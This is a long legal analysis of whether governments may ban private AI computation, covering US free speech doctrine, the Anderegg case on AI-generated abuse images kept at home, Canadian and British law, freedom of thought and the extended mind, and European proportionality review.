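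Outside national security, courts can strike down a law because the evidence for it is uncertain. California banned the sale of violent video games to children, relying on studies that found a correlation between such games and aggression. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court applied strict scrutiny and struck down the ban because the studies did not show that the games caused the aggression. Uncertainty counted against the state, whereas in *TikTok* a reasonable inference had been enough. The different tests explain part of that contrast, and the Court's deference on national security explains much of the rest. That deference gives governments an incentive to describe their concerns as security matters.

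### Vague laws and overbroad laws

Courts can also strike down a law for vagueness, however good the reasons for it. A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if police and juries can apply it more or less as they please. In *Smith v. Goguen* (1974), Massachusetts had sentenced a young man to six months in jail for treating the American flag "contemptuously" after he sewed a small one to the seat of his trousers. The Supreme Court ruled for him because people wore flags in many casual ways and the law gave police no standard for deciding which were contemptuous. The plaintiffs in *Holder* lost their vagueness claim because the word "training" clearly covered the lessons they planned to give, even though it may be unclear in other cases.

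A law is overbroad if it prohibits too much protected speech, even if its wording is clear. Federal law once made it a crime to sell pictures of an animal being killed or wounded if the act was illegal where the seller did business. Congress was targeting "crush videos", in which people torture small animals for viewers' sexual gratification. Prosecutors used the law against Robert Stevens, who sold films of dogfights. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court struck it down because it also covered hunting magazines and videos, which became illegal to sell wherever that kind of hunting was banned. The government promised to prosecute only extreme cruelty, but the Court refused to uphold the law on that basis. Congress passed a narrower law later that year.

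Courts strike down a law for overbreadth only if the protected speech it forbids is substantial compared with what it may lawfully forbid. The doctrine is powerful because a defendant can use it even if the government could have punished his own speech under a narrower law. The Supreme Court relied on it in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, a case about computer-generated images.

### Working through a statute

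These decisions can be put in an order that works for most statutes:

1. Start with what the challenger wants to do, and set aside whatever else the law covers. A law that is mostly about conduct may still restrict this person's speech, as in *Chiles*.
2. If the act expresses nothing, and the law doesn't inevitably single out people engaged in expression, the First Amendment is no help (*Arcara*), unless officials are using the law as a pretext.
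3. If the act is expressive, check whether it belongs to a category that states have long been able to punish, such as fraud, or forms part of a separate crime. Advocacy of crime qualifies only if it meets the *Brandenburg* test.
4. Otherwise, suppose the act communicated nothing. If the government would still have its reason for the ban, expect intermediate scrutiny. If the reason disappears, expect strict scrutiny, and if the law also favours one side of an argument, expect it to fail. *Paxton* is an exception for age checks that keep children from sexual material.
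5. Look at the government's evidence. A reasonable inference from a substantial record can be enough under intermediate scrutiny, but strict scrutiny requires firmer proof. Expect judges to defer more on national security.
6. Finally, read the statute for vague terms and for protected speech it forbids along with its real target. A law that passes every other step can still fail this one.

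## Can the state punish what a person generates and keeps at home?

The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, so American governments may ban it. Under the Supreme Court's 1973 test, a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A state can imprison someone for selling such a work but generally can't punish him for keeping it at home. The Court based that exception more on protecting thought than on protecting speech, and people who generate pictures on their own computers now rely on it.

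### Films in a desk drawer

Police in Georgia searched Robert Stanley's house for evidence of illegal bookmaking. They found three reels of film in a desk drawer, watched them on his projector and arrested him for possessing obscene material. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction, declaring that the state has no business telling people what they may read or watch alone at home.

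Georgia claimed a right to protect Stanley's mind from the effects of obscenity, and the Court replied that a government may not try to control a person's private thoughts. Georgia also argued that obscene films could lead to sexual crimes. The Court answered that, given what was known at the time, the state could no more ban possession of the films for that reason than it could ban possession of chemistry books because readers might use them to make spirits at home.

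The decision was narrow. In a footnote the justices left open whether a state may forbid people to possess other material, such as defence secrets, for compelling reasons. Over the next four years the Court upheld bans on importing obscene films for personal use and on carrying them across state lines. Justice Hugo Black complained in a 1971 dissent that *Stanley* might protect only a man who writes salacious books in his attic, prints them in his basement and reads them in his living room. Black was being sarcastic, but his description nearly fits someone who runs an image generator on a laptop at home.

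### Photographs of real children

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that states may ban sexual images of real children even if the images are not obscene. Making them requires abusing a child, the pictures are a permanent record that harms the child again as they circulate, and sales give abusers a motive to make more.

Police in Ohio later found four such photographs in Clyde Osborne's home, and he argued that *Stanley* protected him. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court held that a state may forbid people to possess these images even at home. Ohio was trying to protect children by destroying the market for the photographs, rather than to protect the owner's mind as Georgia had in *Stanley*. The justices added that abusers show such pictures to other children to draw them into sexual activity. The privacy of the home is therefore not an absolute defence, but the state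 needs a reason that concerns somebody other than the owner.

### Pictures of children who do not exist

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any sexually explicit image that "appears to be" of a minor, including computer-generated ones. The Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The extension was not limited to obscenity, so it threatened serious work about teenage sexuality. Justice Anthony Kennedy's examples included *Romeo and Juliet* and the film *American Beauty*. *Ferber* and *Osborne* did not support the extension, because both decisions rested on harm to the children in the pictures.

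The government offered four other arguments, and the Court rejected them all:

- Abusers could use the images to seduce children. Kennedy replied that the government can't ban speech fit for adults merely because children might see it.
- The images whet paedophiles' appetites and encourage them to commit crimes. The Court saw only a remote connection between the pictures and any abuse, and Kennedy called the right to think the beginning of freedom.
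- Banning virtual images would help to eliminate the market for real ones. The Court found this implausible, since few pornographers would risk prosecution for abusing real children if invented ones would do.
- Prosecutors struggle to prove that a picture shows a real child when virtual ones look the same. The Court held that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech.

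New evidence could weaken two of these answers. The Court left room for the government to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between the images and abuse, and it was guessing how pornographers behave when it described the market. Its answers about seduction and proof rest mostly on principle, although Justice Clarence Thomas thought the answer about proof might have to change with technology.

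Congress tried again in 2003 with a ban limited to obscene images of minors, whether or not the minor exists. This corrected the main defect of the 1996 law, but the new law conflicted with *Stanley*, which allows people to keep obscene material at home.

### United States v. Anderegg

In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated abuse images and had explained how he made them. Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. According to the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors allege that he installed Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, on his personal laptop, added components that extended what it could depict, and generated hundreds of illegal images. The Independent reports that his devices held more than 13,000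 AI-generated images, though not all of them were sexual images of children. The government concedes that the charged images do not depict a real child.

The Justice Department's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors* (2024) quotes Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco as saying that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM", where CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. Her position is morally defensible, but since 2002 the Supreme Court has treated computer-generated images differently from images of real children.

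A grand jury charged Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring obscene material to someone under sixteen. The Justice Department's indictment dates the transfer to October 7, 2023 and the possession to a period beginning on October 20, so the possession charge did not depend on what he had sent. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Anderegg*, he asked the court to dismiss the production and possession charges, arguing that he had a right to make and keep obscene material in his own home. In 2025 Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge but not the other three, and the government appealed. Anderegg could not yet appeal the ruling on production, since defendants normally have to wait until they are convicted.

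On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, unanimously agreed with Peterson. Judge Lee's opinion, reprinted in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), rejected the government's two attempts to distinguish *Stanley*. The government first pointed out that Anderegg's laptop had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. Lee replied that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene material depicting adults, but Lee read it as a decision about the home, not about what the films showed.

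Prosecutors then had to show that the images were more like the photographs in *Osborne* than like Stanley's films. They argued that abusers could use the images to groom children, that viewing them makes abuse seem normal, that a ban would shrink the market for real images, and that investigators could no longer tell real pictures from generated ones. Lee found that the Supreme Court had already rejected each argument in 2002. The government had not supplied the stronger evidence the Court had invited, and Lee found the research inconclusive. The US Sentencing Commission found in 2021 that 43.9 percent of possession offenders had also engaged in aggravating conduct. But in 2012 it had reported that most research did not show that viewing child pornography, without other risk factors, causes people to commit sex offences. Figures about convicted offenders can't show whether viewing the pictures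 causes abuse, because the same interest may lead a person to both.

The judges admitted to "some misgivings" about the result but held that only the Supreme Court could change its own precedents. They found the statute unconstitutional only as applied to Anderegg, so prosecutors can still use it in cases with different facts, such as possession outside the home.

Lee also wrote a concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined, asking the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises. He cited Thomas's 2002 concurrence, in which Thomas warned that the government might have a compelling interest in regulating "some narrow category" of lawful speech if technology made it impossible to prove that real pictures were real. Lee noted that some experts say this may already have happened. He also raised an argument that prosecutors had not made, about the images used to train generators, but said the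 record contained too little information to decide it.

Several commentators want the Supreme Court to act. PACT, a child-protection group, criticizes the ruling in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, thinks the justices should at least reconsider their reasoning from 2002, and von Spakovsky and Peluso (2026), in *Clarence Thomas offers a path to ban realistic AI child abuse images*, would build on Thomas's concurrence. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, was still calling on the Court to clarify the law in November. The government ordinarily has 90 days to ask for Supreme Court review, and that period ended on November 23 unless it obtained an extension or first sought a rehearing. It is unclear whether the government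 did either or filed a petition.

### Can making be a crime if keeping is not?

Anderegg may keep the pictures, but on the production charge he can go to prison for having made them, and federal law sets a minimum of five years for production. Anyone who generates a picture at home and saves it has produced it, and the saved file is good evidence that he did, so his right to keep it gives him very little protection.

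Before image generators, federal law already let a person keep an obscene film at home but gave nobody the right to sell it to him. In October 2025, the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images in *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, rejecting the argument that the conviction was invalid because the images showed no real children. A collector can therefore be allowed to keep such a drawing at home and still have committed a crime by receiving it.

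The state has a separate reason to regulate sales, imports and deliveries, though, because they take place outside the home and involve other people. That reason is missing when someone generates a picture on his own laptop and shows it to nobody. Suppose a man draws an obscene picture from his imagination, looks at it and burns it. It would be odd to protect him while he looks at the drawing but not while he draws it, since the drawing is if anything closer to his thoughts than a film he bought from a stranger. (Whether the same is true of a picture that a model composed depends on whether a computer's work can count as its owner's thought, which is a separate question.)

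The government can reasonably reply that the Court wrote in *Stanley* of "mere possession", while a person who generates a picture creates something new. It can add that a generator can produce thousands of realistic pictures in the time it takes to draw one, and that any of them might leak. Anderegg allegedly sent some of his to a child. But a stored film can leak too, and *Stanley* still protected its owner. Sending the pictures to a child is a separate crime, and prosecutors have charged Anderegg with it.

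On a computer, making is even harder to distinguish from keeping. English courts have held that a person who downloads an indecent photograph "makes" one, because the computer creates a new copy. If American judges took that view, opening a lawfully kept file could count as production.

The reasoning in *Stanley* is therefore hard to apply to possession but not creation, at least where everything happens inside the home and no real child is involved. Courts can still limit the holding to possession, and for now they probably will. The Supreme Court has repeatedly told lower courts not to read *Stanley* broadly, and Peterson has already allowed the production charge to go ahead.

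Juries are convicting people of producing obscene images with AI. In June 2026, a federal jury in Springfield took about 50 minutes to convict a man named Koppenhaver of this and of receiving child pornography (Justice Department, 2026). His case does not test whether the state can punish what a person generates and keeps at home, because he used an image-generation website and the likenesses of real celebrities.

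### Canada's exception for private creations

The Supreme Court of Canada faced the same problem in *R v Sharpe* (2001) and also protected the making. The authorities had charged Robin Sharpe with possessing child pornography, including stories he had written. Canadian law covered writing and pictures, and the court held that it applied to imaginary as well as real children.

The judges accepted the government's account of the harm more readily than their American colleagues did. They required only a reasoned apprehension of harm, not scientific proof, and on that basis accepted that the material could feed some offenders' fantasies and help them groom children. They upheld most of the law but read in two exceptions, which courts apply as if Parliament had written them into the statute. One protects writing or pictures that a person created alone and keeps solely for personal use. The other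 protects private recordings of lawful sexual activity, made by or showing the person who keeps them.

Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin reasoned that a ban on private creations comes very close to controlling thought and adds little to the protection of children. She applied the exceptions to the crime of making child pornography too, because otherwise a person might go to prison for writing a diary he could lawfully keep.

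The first exception may not cover AI images. A person who writes a story with a word processor still creates it alone, because the software supplies none of the story, but an image generator supplies nearly everything the prompt leaves out, using what it learned from other people's pictures. McLachlin was also thinking mainly of journals and drawings, and a realistic picture would be much more useful than either to someone grooming a child. A Canadian judge could exclude generated images by reading "alone" strictly.

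### Britain's ban on the tool

Britain has no equivalent of *Stanley*. Making or possessing AI-generated abuse images was already a crime there, even at home. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on April 29, also made it a crime to possess a model specially adapted to produce them.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt "a thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply a thing made or adapted for that use. "Thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, which is broad enough to cover both a file of model weights and a website. The maximum sentence is five years. A person has a defence if they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the thing was, or if they were sent it without asking and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Investigators, the intelligence services and the communications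 regulator Ofcom have further defences. The section was not yet in force in late July 2026.

A person can commit this offence without ever running the model, so prosecutors don't have to prove what the owner generated. The offence does not cover ordinary models. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse images and will not criminalise AI developers. Hard cases will involve add-ons that improve a model's sexual images in general, because people can use the same file lawfully or unlawfully.

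The act also makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs. The offence does not cover merely having such a tool, so Parliament did not criminalise possession of every harmful image tool.

An American version of section 72 might survive *Stanley* more easily than a ban on keeping pictures. Stanley had a right to watch his films, but a court might regard a file of weights as equipment, since it displays nothing until its owner runs it. The government would still have to answer the argument that weights are speech and explain why it may ban a tool for making material that the tool's owner may lawfully keep.

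### Real victims of invented images

Some generated images involve real children. Offenders can adapt a model to reproduce a particular child's face, and the British factsheet cites a webpage with links to models featuring 128 named victims of abuse. Such a picture can humiliate the child or be used for blackmail, even though the scene never happened. In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Court did not rule on a separate provision covering altered photographs of real children, but remarked that they were closer to the images in *Ferber*. Pfefferkorn (2024) likewise writes in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* that some AI-generated abuse material is protected speech, but fake pornographic images of real girls are not. The state has its best case for punishing possession at home when the images depict real children, because it is then protecting someone other than the owner, as it was in *Osborne*.

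The argument about training data is less certain. Lee cited research showing that a major dataset used to train image generators contained hundreds of abuse images. If developers or offenders want such images for training, he suggested, generated pictures could increase demand for real abuse. That would undercut the Court's 2002 answer about the market, which assumed that invented pictures would replace real ones, because real pictures would be used to make the generated ones.

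The strength of this argument depends on the model. The factsheet describes offenders who train models on large quantities of abuse imagery, and someone who seeks out such a model adds to that demand. But general image generators are trained on enormous collections that developers gather automatically. A person who downloads one pays nobody for abuse images and may not know that the collection contained any. The argument therefore supports a law like section 72, or a ban on training models with abuse images, better than it supports a ban on every invented picture.

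Generated images also take up investigators' time, and any hours they spend looking for a child who does not exist leave less time to find real children. American platforms send reports of suspected abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which received about 36.2 million in 2023, according to NAAG's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026). Only around 4,700 of those concerned generative AI, or about one in 7,700, but the technology has improved a great deal since. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025. The factsheet calls that an increase of 26,385 percent, which implies a starting point of 13. Pfefferkorn expected platforms to report every such image, lawful or not, and overload the system.

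This is a serious problem, but it arises mostly from pictures that people share. A picture that never leaves a laptop leads to no report. It adds to the police's work when they seize the laptop for some other reason and have to check thousands of files for real victims. Data in the files sometimes makes this easier, as in Koppenhaver's case, where it showed that he had made the images with an AI website. But an offender can remove such data or disguise a photograph of a real child as a generated picture. Thomas's proposal would be more persuasive if prosecutors could show that they were losing cases for this reason.

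### Applying the cases to the image ban

The image ban forbids generating pictures, not keeping them, so the ruling on Anderegg's possession charge does not directly protect anyone from it. The ban's problem is that, like the 1996 law, it covers all sexual images of children, including ones with serious artistic value. If prosecutors used it against an animator working on a film about teenage lovers, she could rely on *Free Speech Coalition*, and a court might well strike down the whole ban as overbroad.

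Congress could fix most of this by limiting the ban to obscene images and images of identifiable children. The government could then enforce it against people who publish or send such pictures, or who depict a child they know. It would probably also win against a man who generates an obscene picture of an invented child on his own laptop and shows it to nobody, but only because courts read *Stanley* narrowly. In his case, the state has the weakest evidence of harm to others and comes closest to punishing someone for what he imagines. Police would also rarely learn of the picture without searching his home or computer.

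## Can work done by a computer count as its owner's thought?

A person who questions a model on her own laptop and shows nobody the answers has at best a disputed free speech claim. Freedom of thought protects even what a person never shares, and human rights law treats it as absolute. So if running a program can be a way of thinking, a government cannot justify a ban on it by proving that the program is dangerous.

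### A right without exceptions

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty in force since 1976, gives everyone "freedom of thought, conscience and religion". Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives the same freedom, as does Article 10 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the EU wrote to match Article 9.

The absolute protection covers what happens in a person's mind, which lawyers call the *forum internum*, but not how the person manifests a belief. *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought* (Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues, 2022) explains that judges cannot balance the *forum internum* against public safety. The Covenant does not let states suspend this protection even in a public emergency.

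One reason for such strong protection was that it was easy to promise, since nobody expected a government to be able to break it. McCarthy-Jones (2019), in *The Autonomous Mind*, notes that some delegates who drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the 1940s thought a right to purely inner freedom was unnecessary because nobody could reach the mind. McCarthy-Jones gives a better reason for the protection, which is that people who don't control their own minds cannot meaningfully choose their laws or their lives.

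Courts have hardly developed the right. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief, found in *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021) that the European Court of Human Rights avoids it and that the UN's Human Rights Committee nearly always decides such cases under other rights. He proposed four elements:

- Nobody has to reveal their thoughts.
- The state may not punish people for thoughts, including fantasies and intentions they have not carried out.
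- Nobody may alter a person's thoughts by coercion, by changing the brain without consent, or by manipulation.
- States may have a duty to create conditions in which people can think freely, though Shaheed was uncertain what that would require.

A ban on computation mainly raises the question of whether the state is punishing people for their thoughts. A user might also argue that the state must leave her the tools she needs to think, but some of the people Shaheed consulted feared that governments would use a duty to improve the conditions for thought as an excuse to control information.

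### Thinking about a crime in a park

The US Constitution does not mention freedom of thought, but the Supreme Court has often praised it. In *Palko v. Connecticut* (1937), Justice Benjamin Cardozo called freedom of thought and speech "the matrix" of nearly every other freedom, though the case was about whether a state could try a man twice for the same killing. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Court ruled that schools could not make the children of Jehovah's Witnesses salute the flag, because the First Amendment keeps officials out of "the sphere of intellect and spirit". Neither decision defines the boundary between thought and action.

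The Seventh Circuit had to draw that line in *Doe v. City of Lafayette* (2004). In January 2000, a man with several convictions for sexual offences against children stopped at a park in Lafayette, Indiana. He watched some young teenagers for fifteen to thirty minutes and thought about sexual contact with them. He left without approaching them, telling himself that he had to go before he did something. He then contacted his psychologist. Somebody reported the incident to his former probation officer. Although his sentence and probation were over, the city banned him indefinitely from all its parks, including the golf course and swimming pools.

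In June 2003 two of three judges found for him, and Judge Williams (2003) wrote that the ban violated his freedom of thought. The judges said that nobody would punish a former bank robber for standing in a bank's car park and thinking about robbing it (quoted in The Washington Times, 2003).

The full court reheard the case and upheld the ban by eight votes to three. Judge Ripple (2004) accepted that the government may not punish "pure thought", but held that this principle invalidates only rules aimed at thought alone. He reasoned that any rule about conduct has some effect on what people think, and that Doe had gone out looking for children. He relied on a 1973 Supreme Court decision, which said that the government may regulate drug sales but not a drug addict's fantasies.

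Williams, now dissenting, answered that without Doe's thoughts (and perhaps his record) the city would have had no interest in his walk. That seems right about the city's reasons. In criminal law, intent often determines whether an act is legal, but a conviction for attempt also requires proof of a substantial step toward the crime. Doe had stood by a baseball field and gone home. The majority did not require such a step because it treated the ban as a civil measure rather than a punishment.

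*Doe* is discouraging for anyone challenging a ban on computation. Typing a question and running a model are at least as much conduct as standing in a park, so a court following Ripple would say the ban concerns thought plus conduct. The user would have to show that running the model was itself part of her thinking.

### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that if we would call a process thinking when it happened inside the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens outside. Their first example is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player needs about 300 milliseconds to choose the rotation button and turn a shape on the screen, but about 1,000 to turn it in her imagination, so players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit.

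They then made a similar argument about beliefs. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because he uses the notebook as she uses her memory. Four features of his case persuaded them:

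- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what he reads there automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

They were unsure whether the last feature was necessary. They also suggested that interfering with a person's surroundings might sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

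In *Freedom of Thought for the Extended Mind*, Blitz (2010) asked whether American officials may restrict technologies that change how people think, such as drugs that improve concentration. He argued that "freedom of mind" gives people the power to reshape their own thinking. McCarthy-Jones would give absolute protection to diaries and internet searches. Clark and Chalmers doubted in 1998 that using the internet would meet their conditions for being part of a person's mind, but McCarthy-Jones thinks smartphones have changed that.

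McCarthy-Jones also cites a study of searches before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance. Searches for terms that might get someone in trouble with the government fell by about 10 percent. This is good evidence that people search differently when they think someone is watching. It doesn't show that searching is thinking, since people also talk differently on a phone they believe is tapped.

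Shaheed cites Jan Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar in Hamburg, among others, for the view that thought can extend beyond the head. Bublitz also argues, with Ligthart and other colleagues, that judges need not wait for scientists to agree on what thought is. The law has its own definitions of intent and torture, and they think it should likewise define thought to suit the purposes of the right to freedom of thought. *What Is Thought and What Makes It Free?* (O'Callaghan and Shiner, 2025) proposes one such definition, under which writing a diary or searching the internet would get absolute protection only when a person does it for self-government.

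### Four tools

Clark and Chalmers wrote their conditions for stored beliefs, so the conditions fit some tools better than others.

| Tool | Regularly consulted? | Easily available? | Automatically accepted? | Accepted in the past? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diary used as Otto used his notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A calculator its owner always carries | For sums | Yes | Usually | No, the answer is new |
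| An AI assistant on the user's own laptop | Perhaps | Yes | It shouldn't be | Only for notes she gave it |
| A training run in a data centre | No | No | No | No |

Most people rarely consult their diaries, so few diaries would qualify as a store of beliefs. Writing one can still be a way of thinking, and Clark and Chalmers mention a philosopher who develops her ideas as she writes. The calculator likewise more plausibly counts as part of a thinking process than as a store of beliefs. For a process, Clark and Chalmers mainly require that the tool be reliably available when the person needs it and that she work through the problem with it.

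The assistant is the hardest case. If a woman's assistant searches her notes before it answers and finds an address she wrote down last year, she is using it much as Otto used his notebook. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that Clark, Paul Smart and Robert Clowes argued in 2025 that language models which look up documents in this way fit the theory well. But the paper itself holds that a properly used language model is "consulted, not extended", because people should check its answers, and so it fails the theory's original conditions.

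If automatic acceptance were the legal test, a woman who believed everything her assistant told her would have a stronger claim to freedom of thought than one who checked what it said. A right meant to protect independent minds should not favour people for giving up their independence, so courts would need a different test even if the philosophers are correct about Otto.

A training run has the weakest claim to count as its owner's thought. The engineers who start it don't learn what the model learns, and the chips do nearly all the work, so the run isn't part of any particular person's thinking. Someone could argue that training is still thinking, since we would call it learning if a person adjusted billions of connections in her own head, but that wouldn't make it the engineers' thinking. A developer who challenges the training ban would do better to rely on free speech.

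### Is the tool part of the mind or only connected to it?

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, cited in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026), think Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. A mathematician's pencil affects her reasoning at every step, but it doesn't reason. They add that brain states have meaning in their own right, whereas marks in a notebook mean something only because people have agreed on how to read them.

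Defenders of the extended mind can reply that a single nerve cell doesn't reason either, and that their claim is about the whole system of person and tool. This answers the joke about the pencil, but a court would still need to know which connections are close enough to make a person and a tool one system.

*On the phone or in the phone?*, a post on the blog Conscious Entities, objects that a phone's computations are completely separate from the brain's, and that we experience only their results. That is true, but we don't experience most of what our brains do either, such as how we retrieve a name from memory. If only processes we consciously experience counted as thought, much of ordinary thinking wouldn't count.

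### Can an absolute right cover so much?

For lawyers, the bigger problem is that an absolute right has no exceptions. If a diary counts as thought, police can never read a murder suspect's diary, even with a warrant. Police also often use suspects' search histories as evidence, as The Conversation points out in *Freedom of thought is being threatened*. The legal scholar Malcolm Evans, whom Ligthart and colleagues discuss, warned that a broad reading of "thought" might prohibit advertising, because advertisers try to change people's minds.

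Counting a computer's work as its user's thought could also restrict companies' freedom to withdraw products. Bye and Kuhlmann report that OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users. If the model had been part of those users' minds, a state with a duty to protect thought would arguably have had to stop OpenAI from withdrawing it.

No court is likely to accept all this. Judges would probably make exceptions, and once they had allowed a warrant for thoughts in a notebook, they could more easily allow one for thoughts in the head. McCarthy-Jones himself imagines a judge authorising a brain scan to search somebody's mind. Extending the right could therefore weaken its protection of the mind, where it matters most.

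O'Callaghan and Shiner's limit to self-government would reduce the problem, but somebody would have to decide whether a given diary entry served self-government, and could hardly do so without reading it. Shaheed noted that the right to privacy already protects diaries and search histories, though a state can override it for good reasons. Protecting most tools through privacy seems better. The government would have to justify interfering with them, and the mind itself would keep its absolute protection.

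A separate objection is that a computation can help its owner hurt other people, so it should not be treated as private. McCarthy-Jones concedes that thoughts are not harmless, since people plan crimes in their heads. He compares reckless thinking to reckless driving, which the law punishes for the risk even when nobody gets hurt. In his view, we protect thought anyway because it is so important to society. He also points to research showing that people's beliefs often predict their behaviour poorly. These replies work well for a person who is only imagining something, but less well for software that can act before its owner has made up her mind.

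### Two chemists

Suppose one chemist uses pencil and paper to work out how to make a mass-casualty weapon. Another has a model on her own computer work it out, then reads the answer. Neither tells anyone or buys any materials. Courts have not settled how freedom of thought applies to either chemist, but they could set the limit of protected thought in at least three places.

**Who does the reasoning.** On this view, the state may not punish the chemist with the pencil because she is thinking, whereas the chemist who uses a model has handed the thinking to a machine. This fits the idea that freedom of thought protects the use of one's own reason. But people divide work with models in many different ways. *Doom Researching* (2026) distinguishes a researcher who has AI find a reference from one who has it decide what conclusions to draw, with summaries somewhere in between. If the second chemist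 designed the weapon herself and the model only checked her arithmetic, she would have nearly as good a claim to protection as the first. A prosecutor would have to study her questions to find out how much of the thinking was hers, which is intrusive for a rule meant to protect free thought. The rule would also give the least protection to people who need the most help. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that sustained exchanges with a model support thinking and learning for many people, including neurodivergent users whom institutions tend to misunderstand.

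**Whether the result leaves the person's control.** Under this test, both chemists could work out how to make the weapon, but they would lose their protection once they published the design or started to build it. The test is fairly easy to apply, and it is close to the treaties' distinction between holding a belief and manifesting it and to the Supreme Court's reasoning about private films in *Stanley*. A government would object that by then it may be too late, because a person with working instructions needs much less time to carry out an attack. It could still prosecute her for buying materials or attempting an attack, but it could not enforce the weapons-design ban against someone who kept the design to herself.

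The answer depends partly on **whether the process itself creates a risk**. Pencil marks can't hurt anyone, and neither can a model that only writes an answer on a screen. Any danger comes from what the reader does later. But if the second chemist's model can order chemicals or operate laboratory equipment, it may do harm before she has decided anything, and she could no longer claim to be only thinking. A training run would also fall outside the protection if it might produce a model that acts in ways nobody intended. However, the government must not count the chemist's new knowledge as the risk. The chemist with the pencil has the same knowledge, so counting it would let the government punish people for what they have worked out in their heads.

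The risk of the process seems the best test for ruling out absolute protection, because it concerns what the machine does. Computations that this test doesn't rule out aren't necessarily thought. A model that only writes answers could still be a tool, which the state may regulate if it has good enough reasons.

The government's best reason in the weapons case is that a model gives a novice abilities she would not otherwise have. This reason concerns the machine and would not apply to anyone working on paper. It is also a much weaker reason to punish an expert who used the model to save an afternoon on work she could have done by hand. To punish her but not a colleague who did the same work on paper, the government would have to argue that police can't tell experts from novices and so need a simple rule. The need for a simple rule may be a good reason to restrict a tool, but it could never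 justify restricting thought.

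## How would European courts judge a ban?

If a program is a tool rather than part of its owner's mind, European law lets the state restrict it for good enough reasons. European judges apply much the same test, proportionality, to limits on speech, science, business and property, so they can rule on a ban without deciding whether running a program is speech. American judges must first choose a level of scrutiny.

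### The courts and the rights

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg covers the 46 states that are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg interprets EU law, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds EU institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law. A purely national ban on training runs could therefore come before the Strasbourg court, and an EU-wide ban before the Luxembourg court.

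| Right | Convention | Charter | Who might rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression and information | Article 10 | Article 11 | Someone who makes pictures with a model or reads its answers |
| Arts and scientific research | No separate article | Article 13 | A university laboratory that trains models |
| Running a business | No separate article | Article 16 | An AI company |
| Property | Article 1 of Protocol 1 | Article 17 | The owner of the chips |

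States may limit all of these rights, unlike freedom of thought. Article 52(1) of the Charter allows a limit if the law provides for it, if it is a necessary and proportionate way to serve the general interest or protect other people's rights, and if it respects the "essence" of the right, a core that a government may not destroy for any reason. A cap on the size of training runs would probably leave that core intact, but a ban on all machine learning research might not.

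### The test, step by step

If a European government adopted the training ban, a court would work through six steps:

1. The challenger shows that the ban interferes with a right. This is easy for a company that wants to make a bigger run, since the ban restricts its business even if training is not expression.
2. The government shows that the ban has a basis in law, clear enough for people to predict what it forbids. A number of operations is clear, provided the law explains how to count them (for example, whether later fine-tuning adds to the total).
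3. The ban must have a legitimate aim. Article 10 of the Convention lists the permitted aims for limits on expression, and they include national security, public safety and the prevention of crime.
4. The ban must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim. A company could point out that the ban would have missed most of Anthropic's frontier models. The government could reply that a measure can help without solving the whole problem.
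5. The ban must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work as well. EU law already makes developers of the largest models assess and reduce risks, and the government would have to explain why that isn't enough.
6. The good the ban does must outweigh the damage to the right. Lawyers call this step balancing.

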